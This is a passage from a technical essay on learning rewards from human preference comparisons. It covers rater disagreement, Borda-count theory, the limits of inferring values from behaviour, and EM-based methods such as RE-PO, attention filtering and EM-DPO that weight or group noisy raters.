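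$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention the comparison receives, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a liking for whichever answer comes first. All three can change from one comparison to the next. If one of two answers about a lease cites a repealed statute and nobody looks it up, $\beta$ is close to zero and the votes split evenly. A Bradley-Terry model reads that split as equal quality, and a thousand more raters who don't look it up will confirm it.

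Shared errors affect class labels too, but a few items with verified labels can expose them. With value judgements, the developer often has to decide first whether a shared tendency is an error. For example, a preference for long answers might be a lazy shortcut or reflect a real taste for detail.

The Dawid-Skene model also treats the items as a fixed population with a fixed share in each class, and assumes that a rater's error rates stay the same throughout. In preference-based training, the outputs come from the policy, so each update changes what raters see next. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) contrasts this with elections, where the candidates are a short, fixed list. Raters' agreement can shift along with the outputs. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated responses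 from four LLMs on five-point scales. Their ratings of whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI system deviated by 0.92 points on average for GPT-5's responses and by 0.76 for Grok-4's. A reliability figure measured on one model's outputs may therefore be wrong for its successor's.

The last difference is how developers use the estimate. A spam filter is used only to predict the label. Developers use an estimate of value to find outputs that people will value more, so training searches for whatever scores highest. This makes rare errors matter far more. Suppose a classifier is 99.9% accurate, but gives inflated scores to the one answer in a thousand that it misjudges. If a policy picks the top-scoring answer from a pool of a thousand, the pool will contain at least one misjudged answer about 63% of the time, and the policy will pick it. A later section covers how optimising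 for approval goes wrong.

### How much do raters disagree?

Paid raters often disagree about LLM outputs even when they share instructions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets that kept every rater's verdict. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

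They then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why, allowing several causes for each:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Raters also disagreed about refusals, for instance about which of two refusals was better. Most of these causes of disagreement are differences in taste or different but sensible readings of the request. The percentages are rough because the samples were small. Three researchers coded 50 pairs from each dataset to check their agreement.

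Reward models trained in the usual way largely fail to capture disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on the majority verdicts in MultiPref. It gave its favoured response an average win probability of 0.79 on pairs where raters agreed, and still gave 0.66 on pairs that most raters had called a tie. The gap in reward between the two responses was similar whether raters agreed or disagreed about which was better.

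Experts disagree too. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' experiment practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then separately rated eight qualities of 360 responses to invented mental health messages. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those concerning attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

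The ratings for professional boundaries show how a class-label model would misread these experts. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. From the ratings alone, this rater seems to have hardly distinguished between responses and contributed almost nothing. The psychiatrist later explained in an interview that a high mark required the response to state that it came from an AI, not a professional, which few did. A colleague was satisfied if the response made no claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both raters applied clear standards consistently.

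Some of the low agreement in the experiment is only a difference in strictness, which a developer could remove by subtracting each rater's average. Some disagreement would remain, because the raters also differed in how they related the qualities to each other. The correlation between marks for empathy and for boundaries was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another. A sample of three raters can show that such differences exist among experts, but not how common they are.

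Variation in ratings can come from something other than error or values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to ambiguity, interpretation and plural values, and cites PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some PRISM raters scored identical exchanges inconsistently. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, or answers from people with no opinion to report. Another 14 looked like preferences that the rater had made up on the spot. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations of a small set of cases chosen for their inconsistency.

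The inconsistent ratings were also skewed in one direction, so averaging over more people won't cancel the error. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

### What does a single reward learn from people who differ?

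Developers usually fit one reward model to all raters' comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what such a model learns when choices depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects the choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income or mood.

Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons between outputs $a$ and $b$ in which raters choose $a$, with $p(a,a)=\tfrac12$. The Borda count of $a$ among $n$ outputs is its average share of the vote:

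$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b).$$

This is a rescaled version of an old voting rule that awards candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward puts the outputs in the same order as their Borda counts. The reason is visible in the equation that holds where the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest:

$$\lambda\, r(a) + \sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b).$$

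Here $\lambda$ is the strength of a small penalty on large rewards. The right side is $n$ times the Borda count of $a$. The left side rises with $r(a)$, so an output with a larger reward must have a larger Borda count.

The theorem requires a finite set of outputs, from which the developer draws pairs uniformly at random and collects unlimited comparisons. The mix of hidden contexts must be the same for every pair. The reward model must be free to give any output any score, and the penalty must be positive unless the loss has a minimum without it. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that gives similar texts similar scores, and it learns from a limited number of comparisons between whatever pairs the policy happened to produce. The Borda ranking is therefore an idealisation of what RLHF learns.

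With only two outputs, the Borda count is just the majority vote, so A beats B in the example above. A third output, C, can change that:

| C's value to the six and the four | Borda order | Order by average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | B 0.63, A 0.57, C 0.30 | B 0.94, A 0.60, C 0.24 |
| 0.95 and 0.5 | A 0.57, C 0.50, B 0.43 | B 0.94, C 0.77, A 0.60 |

In the first case, A beats each of the others six votes to four but still comes second, because B wins every vote against C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this as a known weakness of Borda counting. In the second case, the Borda order is the reverse of the order by average value. Nobody's opinion of A or B differs between the two cases, so their ranking depends on which other outputs the developer included.

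Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. In the first case, the six who favour A could make it rank first by pretending to prefer C to B.

Borda counting discards how strongly people prefer one output to another. In effect, it replaces the value a rater gives an output with the output's percentile in that rater's ranking of all outputs, then averages the percentiles across raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on these users' choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which saves most users a little reading but does great harm to poorer students. However, if hidden context only adds independent, identically distributed noise to each output's value, then under mild conditions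 Borda counting ranks outputs in the same order as their average values.

In general, a better algorithm can't recover the average from the same comparisons. In the first example, if the minority valued A at 0.99 instead of 0, they would still choose B, so the data would be identical. But A's average would rise to 0.996, above B's 0.94. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a mixture of raters whose pooled choices look like complete indifference, although one output has the highest average reward.

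The size of the gap can be estimated if the same person compares the same pair many times and errs more often when the gap is small, because the error rate then depends on the gap's size. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) analyses the natural method of estimating each person's values and averaging the estimates. To reach precision $\varepsilon$, each person must make a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$. With too few comparisons, the method can rank the model with the higher average lower, and recruiting more people doesn't correct the error.

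The effect of hidden context also appears in real training data. In one widely used dataset, raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the whole set isn't told which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such a model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers, so dropping the helpfulness judgements doesn't solve the problem.

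### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not be enough for a developer to tell what that person values. Comparisons are only a small part of that behaviour.

This model represents a person as two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The observer knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ in every possible situation and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

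Any reward function at all can be part of such a pair, because some planner will turn it into the observed behaviour. Consider a tenant who presses thumbs-up. Three extreme explanations fit this and everything else she does:

- She values nothing, and her planner produces these actions regardless.
- She values exactly the actions she takes, and she is perfectly rational.
- She disvalues exactly the actions she takes, and she always picks the worst option open to her.

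Armstrong and Mindermann's central argument is that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives back $\pi$, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$. Each of the three extreme pairs consists of $\pi$ plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

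A realistic pair has to contain much more. For example, people bid more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate description of someone's planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about the extreme pairs, given a reasonable programming language, but their claim that realistic pairs are more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

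If a planner and reward $(p,R)$ fit a person's behaviour, so do $(-p,-R)$, which describe someone with the opposite values who pursues them in the opposite way. This explanation is about equally simple. The same symmetry appears in a Dawid-Skene model when "good" and "bad" are swapped, but that model's restrictions on how raters err usually leave the swap as the only ambiguity, and an item whose true label has been checked can settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann place no restriction on the planner, so the number of rival explanations is unlimited, and nobody has a checked list of the person's true values.

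*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) falls between these extremes. It gives each rater $s$ a competence $\beta_s$ and sets the probability of choosing $w$ over $l$ to $\sigma(\beta_s(r_w-r_l))$. These probabilities stay the same if every reward shifts by the same amount, or if every reward doubles and every competence halves, so the method fixes the average and the spread of the rewards. They also stay the same if all the rewards and competences are multiplied by $-1$. Assuming that most raters have positive competence removes this last ambiguity.

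### Ways to narrow it down

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning values requires normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what counts as rational or what people are likely to want, and no amount of observation can supply them. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants. The Bradley-Terry model also relies on one, that people mostly choose what they value more and err mainly on close calls.

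Xing shows that the ambiguity returns when the assumptions of Bradley-Terry are loosened even modestly. If attention and defaults can vary between comparisons, each choice probability depends on three unknowns, and comparisons alone can't separate them. The fitted ranking can be wrong even when most raters choose the better output in every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and raters choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 55%, and B over C 73%, because C's flaw stands out beside B but not beside A. The Borda counts are 0.52 for A and 0.57 for B, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first.

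Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two LLMs. The votes contained more circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) than sampling noise would explain, and giving each LLM a single score cannot reproduce them. Uneven attention would produce these preferences, but so would a mixture of people with different tastes.

Other kinds of feedback can supply some of the missing equations. In a dataset of perceptual choices, Xing found that response times carried information about the size of the gap between two options, which the choices alone did not. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two absolute questions about each output, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Assume that people's values for an output follow a bell curve with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The share of people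 who place it above a threshold $\tau_k$ is then

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. If "acceptable" sits at 0 and "good" at 1, and 84% of people call an answer acceptable while 50% call it good, then both $r$ and $s$ are 1. Comparisons alone can't determine both quantities. The calculation does assume that everyone means the same thing by "good", which the psychiatrists' marks for boundaries make doubtful.

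Developers can also ask people directly what they want and why. The interviews with the psychiatrists revealed standards that were unclear from the 2,880 ratings each of them gave. Armstrong and Mindermann have reservations about asking, because people's accounts of their own values change with trivial details such as the order of the questions. They also cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. An answer is also a piece of behaviour, so it is evidence about values only if we assume that people usually mean what they say. People make this assumption about each other every day, and it is much weaker than assuming perfect rationality.

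### Judgements that do behave like class labels

The class-label model still fits many judgements well. For example, whether a program passes its tests or a lease requires the landlord's consent doesn't depend on the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues, though critical of how developers use ratings, accept that disagreement is mostly random error when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that records those views without distortion. They think many training tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially when one response is clearly better.

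When a question has a correct answer, respecting every opinion would do harm. If four in ten raters wrongly believe that tenants may sublet without consent, a model trained to accommodate their view will give some tenants bad legal advice. A class-label model rightly treats those four raters as mistaken.

Defenders of standard methods can also argue that richer noise models, with separate parameters for raters and items, could account for any structure in the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, rewrite a question that people read in different ways, and preserve a real difference in values, and a single noise parameter can't distinguish these cases. Another objection is that human preferences will matter less as developers train on verifiable rewards, which a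 program can compute by checking the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues don't rule this out, but note that safety training and personalisation still depend on people's judgements.

Many verdicts mix a class label with a value judgement. A tenant who marks down a correct but curt answer may think it contains a legal error or may dislike its tone. The developer can ask about correctness and style separately, then pool the correctness answers across raters and keep each style answer linked to the person who gave it. This works best where raters can recognise a correct answer. When the psychiatrists rated eight qualities, they agreed little on correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence (intraclass correlation 0.20).

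## How can training allow for wrong or conflicting comparisons?

Two tenants might compare the same pair of answers about subletting and choose differently. One of them may have misclicked or chosen without reading, or each may have picked the answer that suits them better. RLHF and DPO treat both choices as equally good evidence about one shared reward. A developer can instead model one of these explanations as a latent variable, estimate it with expectation-maximization (EM), and use the estimate to weight each comparison. Researchers have built models in which this variable is whether a label is correct, how attentive a user is, or which group a rater belongs to.

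### How noisy are comparisons?

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler for the estimate that often 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. It also cites the study as evidence that ten percentage points more noise can lower a trained model's win rate by tens of points. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes a theoretical result by Im and Li that more noise raises the risk of poor performance on new data.

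Conflicting comparisons can come from rater error or from sincere disagreement. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, and most of the causes were differences in taste or in how raters read the request. If every pair had a right answer and each rater independently found it with probability $\eta$, two raters would agree $\eta^2+(1-\eta)^2$ of the time. An error rate of 20% would give 68% agreement, and an error rate of 40% would give 52%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. Anyone setting a noise rate in a training method should first check how much of it reflects sincere disagreement.

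Some noise comes from forcing raters to choose between equally good answers. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry formula to cover ties.

### Is the label correct?

Cao and colleagues' method, RE-PO, gives every rater a reliability and estimates it while training the policy. Write $s_i$ for the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss on comparison $i$, so that $p_i=\sigma(s_i)$ is the policy's probability that the recorded winner would win if nobody made a mistake. Let $\eta_j$ be the reliability of rater $j$. The recorded choice can come about in two ways, either because the error-free choice was the same and the rater recorded it faithfully, or because it was the opposite and the rater got it wrong:

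$$P(\text{recorded choice}) = \eta_j\,p_i + (1-\eta_j)(1-p_i).$$

Cao and colleagues trace the idea to Crowd-BT, a 2013 model that jointly estimated item scores and each crowd worker's reliability. Unlike plain Bradley-Terry, the formula can fit a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer, because at a reliability of 0.5 it gives a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

The E-step applies Bayes' rule to find the probability that the label is correct:

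$$w_i = \frac{\eta_j\,p_i}{\eta_j\,p_i + (1-\eta_j)(1-p_i)}.$$

This multiplies the policy's odds by $\eta_j/(1-\eta_j)$, so a reliability of 0.8 multiplies them by four. At that reliability, the weight is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, if the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.3, and 0.04/0.23, or 0.17, if the policy gives it 0.05.

The M-step has two parts. The policy minimises a loss that splits each comparison between the recorded order and the reverse,

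$$-\sum_i \big[w_i \log p_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

and each rater's new reliability is the average weight of that rater's labels. Recomputing the average over the whole dataset after every update would be slow, so in practice RE-PO moves the old value a tenth of the way towards the average in the current batch. If a rater at 0.8 has two labels in the batch, with the weights 0.63 and 0.17, the reliability drops to 0.76.

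Differentiating the loss shows that a comparison pushes $s_i$ upwards, towards the recorded choice, with strength $w_i-p_i$. For the two cases above, that is 0.33 and 0.12, whereas plain DPO pushes with strength $1-p_i$, or 0.70 and 0.95. The push shrinks for very surprising labels but stays positive as long as the reliability is above one half, because $w_i$ is then always larger than $p_i$. Cao and colleagues write that a low weight flips the direction of training towards the true preference, but under that condition it only weakens the push towards the recorded choice.

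When a rater's estimated reliability falls below one half, the training signal reverses, and each of their votes trains the policy to avoid the answer they chose. A policy that has learned the majority's preferences will push the estimated reliability of a consistent minority towards zero, as the Dawid-Skene model did with the 400 raters who preferred plain answers.

### Does modelling label errors help?

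The main test used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an LLM judges how often a model's answers beat reference answers. One version of the score, the length-corrected win rate, adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. Cao and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). On Mistral, RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. On Llama 3, it raised DPO's from 40.8% to 44.1% and that of IPO, a variant of DPO, from 43.6% to 48.3%. But label smoothing, which assumes that every label has a small chance of being wrong, beat RE-PO with one loss function on each model.

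The seven-point gain is probably a generous estimate. It comes from an initial reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1, the settings that gave the best length-corrected score in the paper's own comparison. With other settings, the method scored between 30.1% and 33.4%, which is 1.6 to 4.9 points above DPO's 28.5%.

The IPO result also mixes two changes, noise handling and a switch to a DPO-style loss. IPO penalises the squared distance between $h$, the gap in log-ratios between the two answers, and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. To convert any loss into a probability, Cao and colleagues subtract the loss for the recorded pair from the loss for the reversed pair and apply the sigmoid. For DPO this gives the Bradley-Terry model. For IPO the difference is $2h/\beta$, so the "robust IPO" is a noise-aware DPO with a different coefficient. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can change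 losses of this kind.

These datasets didn't record who had judged what, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one rater. MultiPref identifies its 227 raters. Training on it with a separate reliability for each rater raised the length-corrected win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3, and a second LLM judge found similar gains. Most raters ended up with reliabilities near 1, but a minority came out much lower whatever the starting value. Cao and colleagues call these raters noisy, but given why people disagree in MultiPref, some may just have unusual tastes.

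### What if the surprising label was right?

A Dawid-Skene model with three raters estimates each rater's reliability from agreement with the other two. RE-PO usually has only one verdict per pair, so it can compare that verdict only with the policy's own preference. Its estimate of a rater's reliability therefore measures how much the rater agrees with the model being trained.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities, but the theorem assumes that the policy's probabilities already match the true ones and aren't all one half. When $p_i$ is known, the likelihood of a rater's choices has a single peak in $\eta_j$, and EM converges to it from any starting point. Assuming correct probabilities is a strong requirement, because training is supposed to find them. Suppose a rater who never errs would choose one response 70% of the time on every pair, but an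 overconfident policy puts that probability at 95%. The rater's estimated reliability then solves $0.95\eta+0.05(1-\eta)=0.7$, which gives about 0.72 instead of 1.

In a controlled test, researchers took GPT-4o's labels as the truth and injected known amounts of noise into a dataset. The estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones. But the model already assumes this kind of noise, so the test can't show how RE-PO treats a rater who knows something the policy doesn't.

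Suppose the policy has learned the common but mistaken belief that tenants may sublet without consent, and a lawyer marks the correct answer as better. The policy gives her choice a probability of 0.05. If her estimated reliability is 0.8, RE-PO gives her label's update a weight of 0.12, about an eighth of DPO's 0.95. If nothing else in the data contradicts her, more labels like hers will still correct the policy, because each update raises the probability of her choice, and the updates get stronger until that probability reaches one third. If most raters share the mistaken belief, her estimated reliability falls with every correction, and once it drops below one half, her labels count as evidence for the wrong answer. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make RE-PO rely on the wrong labels, though they didn't see this happen with the instruction-tuned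 models they used.

A similar problem arises when a minority of raters sincerely disagrees with the majority. If a share $s$ of raters prefers answer A and the reliability is fixed at 0.8, the likelihood is highest when the model gives A a preference probability of $p=(s-0.2)/0.6$. A 60:40 split then gives a probability of 0.67. An 80:20 split gives a probability of 1, because the assumed 20% error rate accounts for the entire minority, whereas plain DPO would give 0.8.

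The weights can still be useful. In one example, the task asked for a single number naming a document's topic. The response labeled as better gave the number and then rambled through a string of invented exercises, while the other gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037, and the label does look wrong. A low weight seems a good reason to have someone recheck a pair, but a weaker reason to discount it automatically.

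### Losses that don't model the raters

Several methods change the DPO loss without estimating anything about individual raters. rDPO uses the corrected loss that Natarajan and colleagues devised for class labels. It requires the flip rate $e$, the overall share of flipped labels, to be known in advance. Its push towards the recorded choice is $\frac{1-e}{1-2e}-p$. The table compares rDPO with the other methods at a flip rate of 20%, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.8.

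| Method | Push when $p=0.05$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| rDPO | 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| RE-PO | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Every label, even a surprising one, has a stronger effect on the model under rDPO than under DPO. Like the class-label version, rDPO relies on errors cancelling over many comparisons. This protects the lawyer, whose label keeps its full force, but a single wrong label does more damage than under DPO. RE-PO instead gives surprising labels less weight.

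Hölder-DPO, like RE-PO, assumes that surprising labels are probably wrong. Cao and colleagues write that a label's influence falls to zero as the label becomes more extreme, and that the developer doesn't need to know the noise rate. ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with down-weighting or discarding highly uncertain examples over several rounds. Both methods share RE-PO's difficulty with surprising labels that are correct, because neither has outside evidence to identify them.

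In Cao and colleagues' experiments, rDPO reached 28.1% on Mistral and 37.3% on Llama 3, and Hölder-DPO reached 30.1% and 39.3%. On Llama 3, both did worse than plain DPO, which reached 40.8%. Cao and colleagues developed a competing method, so someone else needs to confirm the ranking.

### Is the user paying attention?

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but they aren't paid to read the answers carefully. The company can't include test questions with known answers to check their attention, because users decide what to ask. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests generating the two answers with different LLMs, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users will split their choices about evenly.

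Let $q(x)$ be the share of the population that would prefer model A's answer to prompt $x$, and let $a_j$ be the attention of user $j$, between 0 and 1. Cai and Li assume that

$$P(\text{user } j \text{ picks A}) = \tfrac12 + a_j\big(q(x)-\tfrac12\big).$$

A user with zero attention picks A or B with equal probability, and one with full attention chooses like a random member of the population. If the user's prompts resemble everybody else's, averaging over them replaces $q(x)$ with A's overall win rate $m$. The method can then estimate each user's attention from how often they picked A, without looking at the texts.

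Suppose two models have $m=0.74$, and half the users have full attention while the other half have an attention of 0.2. Fully attentive users pick A 74% of the time, and the others pick it 55% of the time. A user who picks A in 7 of 10 comparisons has a 61% chance of being fully attentive, which rises to 90% for one who picks it in 35 of 50. Cai and Li propose accepting a user only when the probability that their attention exceeds a chosen level is at least 95%. Here, that requires picking A in at least 36 of 50 comparisons, and about three in ten fully attentive users would fall short by chance.

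In practice the mix of attention levels is unknown, so EM estimates it. The E-step computes a probability distribution over each user's attention from that user's choices and the current mix. The M-step refits the mix, which might be two types of user or a smooth curve. Cai and Li prove that if $m$ is known and regularity conditions hold, EM converges to the true mix, not just to a local optimum, as the number of users and the number of comparisons per user grow.

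Then they simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices and coin tosses the careless ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, either on all the data or on the 80% of users with the highest estimated attention. In one population, the average attention was 0.75, so about one label in eight was wrong. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate over its untrained version from 58% to 64% on one set of prompts, but only from 67% to 68% on another. How well it works depends on the two models that write the answers:

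| Models writing the answers | A's win rate | No filter | Filter on estimated attention | Filter on true attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

If both answers come from copies of the same model, attentive and careless users look identical, so filtering achieves nothing. A very unequal pair of models makes careless users easy to spot, but Cai and Li cite earlier work finding that too large a gap between the answers can hinder DPO. They also found that the best cut-off varies with the population, since a strict filter helps when many users are careless but wastes data when few are.

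### Reliability and attention are the same quantity

The counts alone can't separate attention from the win rate. If A wins 60% of the time and every user is fully attentive, users pick A in 60% of comparisons. If A always wins and everyone's attention is 0.2, they pick A with probability $0.5+0.2\times0.5$, which is also 0.6. More data won't help, because the probability of each choice depends only on the product of the user's attention and the win rate's distance from one half, $a_j(m-\tfrac12)$.

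Cai and Li solve this by having experts label a few dozen pairs to measure $m$, or by ruling out implausible win rates in advance. A few dozen labels work well if the models are very unequal, but give a poor estimate if they are close. With forty labels and a true win rate of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.08, nearly as large as the 0.1 difference between the win rate and one half. But a filter that keeps the top 80% of users uses only their order, which $m$ doesn't affect as long as A is the better model.

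RE-PO has the same ambiguity, because its likelihood can be rearranged into the same form:

$$\eta_j p_i + (1-\eta_j)(1-p_i) = \tfrac12 + (2\eta_j-1)\big(p_i-\tfrac12\big).$$

An attention of 0.2 corresponds to a reliability of 0.6. The two methods differ only in where they get the probability of an error-free choice. Cai and Li measure its average with outside labels, whereas Cao and colleagues take it from the policy and assume in their theorem that the policy is right. A developer with some expert labels could use them to check the policy's probabilities on the same pairs, which would give RE-PO better support.

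Differences in taste are a harder problem for the attention model, which can mistake them for inattention. If every user judges the same number of pairs, keeping the most "attentive" users means keeping those who most often prefer the stronger model. A careful reader who likes the weaker model's short answers, and so picks each model half the time, gets an attention near zero. So does a user who always prefers the weaker model, even though those choices aren't random, because the attention model doesn't allow negative values. Topic matters too. Model A may be better at code but no better at letters, which would make people who mostly write letters look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or prompts by topic and letting attention vary with the prompt, since people read long answers less carefully.

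### Which group does the rater belong to?

In a third family of models, each rater belongs to one of a few hidden groups with different rewards, so there is no single preference for all raters to get right. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses EM to learn a reward model for each group. It also proves a lower bound on how much a group loses when training uses one reward for everyone. The loss grows with how distinctive the group's choices are and shrinks as its share of the raters rises. In a demonstration with film reviews, the majority wanted positive texts and a minority wanted concise ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive texts and ignored concision.

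EM-DPO, which Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) present in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, skips the reward models and trains one policy per group. Let $\rho_g$ be the share of raters in group $g$, and $P_g(c)$ the probability that group $g$'s policy gives to a choice $c$ under the DPO formula. The E-step finds the probability that rater $j$ belongs to group $g$ from all of that rater's choices together:

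$$\gamma_{jg} = \frac{\rho_g \prod_{c} P_g(c)}{\sum_{h} \rho_h \prod_{c} P_h(c)}.$$

The M-step sets each group's share to the average of these probabilities and trains each policy with DPO on every rater's comparisons, weighted by $\gamma_{jg}$.

Suppose one group prefers technical answers, an equally large group prefers plain ones, and each group's policy gives the answer its group prefers a probability of 0.8. A tenant who picks the technical answer in three of four pairs is sixteen times as likely to belong to the technical group as to the plain one, so $\gamma$, the probability that she belongs to the technical group, is 0.94. All four of her choices, including the plain one, then train the technical policy with a weight of 0.94 and the plain policy with a weight of 0.06. RE-PO would instead try to identify which of her choices were mistakes.

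Chidambaram and colleagues start from a rough clustering of the raters, because if the policies began as identical copies, every rater would fit every group equally well and the copies would never separate. They choose the number of groups by testing several on held-out data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that EM-DPO lacks guarantees and needs extra assumptions to find the types. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) also uses EM to train a mixture, but infers a hidden type for each comparison and lets the mix depend on the prompt. It therefore works without records of who made each comparison, but can't use a rater's other choices to help infer the type.

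### Can pairwise choices reveal hidden groups?

Chidambaram and colleagues report that if each rater makes only one comparison, the data cannot reveal the distribution of tastes, however many raters there are. In their proof, a rater's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and half the raters have the opposite weights from the other half. On any pair of answers, one group chooses the first with probability $\sigma(z)$ and the other with probability $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. The average is $1/2$, so the data are the same as if every rater were indifferent.

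Unequal groups can be just as hard to detect. If 70% of raters have one taste and 30% have the opposite, the share choosing the first answer is $0.7\sigma(z)+0.3\sigma(-z)=0.3+0.4\sigma(z)$. A population in which 40% have the first taste and 60% don't care gives the same formula. The difference matters to a developer because 30% of users in the first population dislike what training will produce.

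Letting raters pick the best of three answers can distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones. Suppose a plain, a middling and a technical answer have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for half of the raters, and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. The raters then choose the answers 44%, 12% and 44% of the time, whereas indifferent raters would choose each a third of the time, so the middling answer's low share reveals the split. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from econometrics, proved by Fox and colleagues in 2012, that one choice per person from at least three options determines the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires that rewards are linear in known features, the features vary enough, extreme tastes are rare enough, and the options people see don't depend on their tastes.

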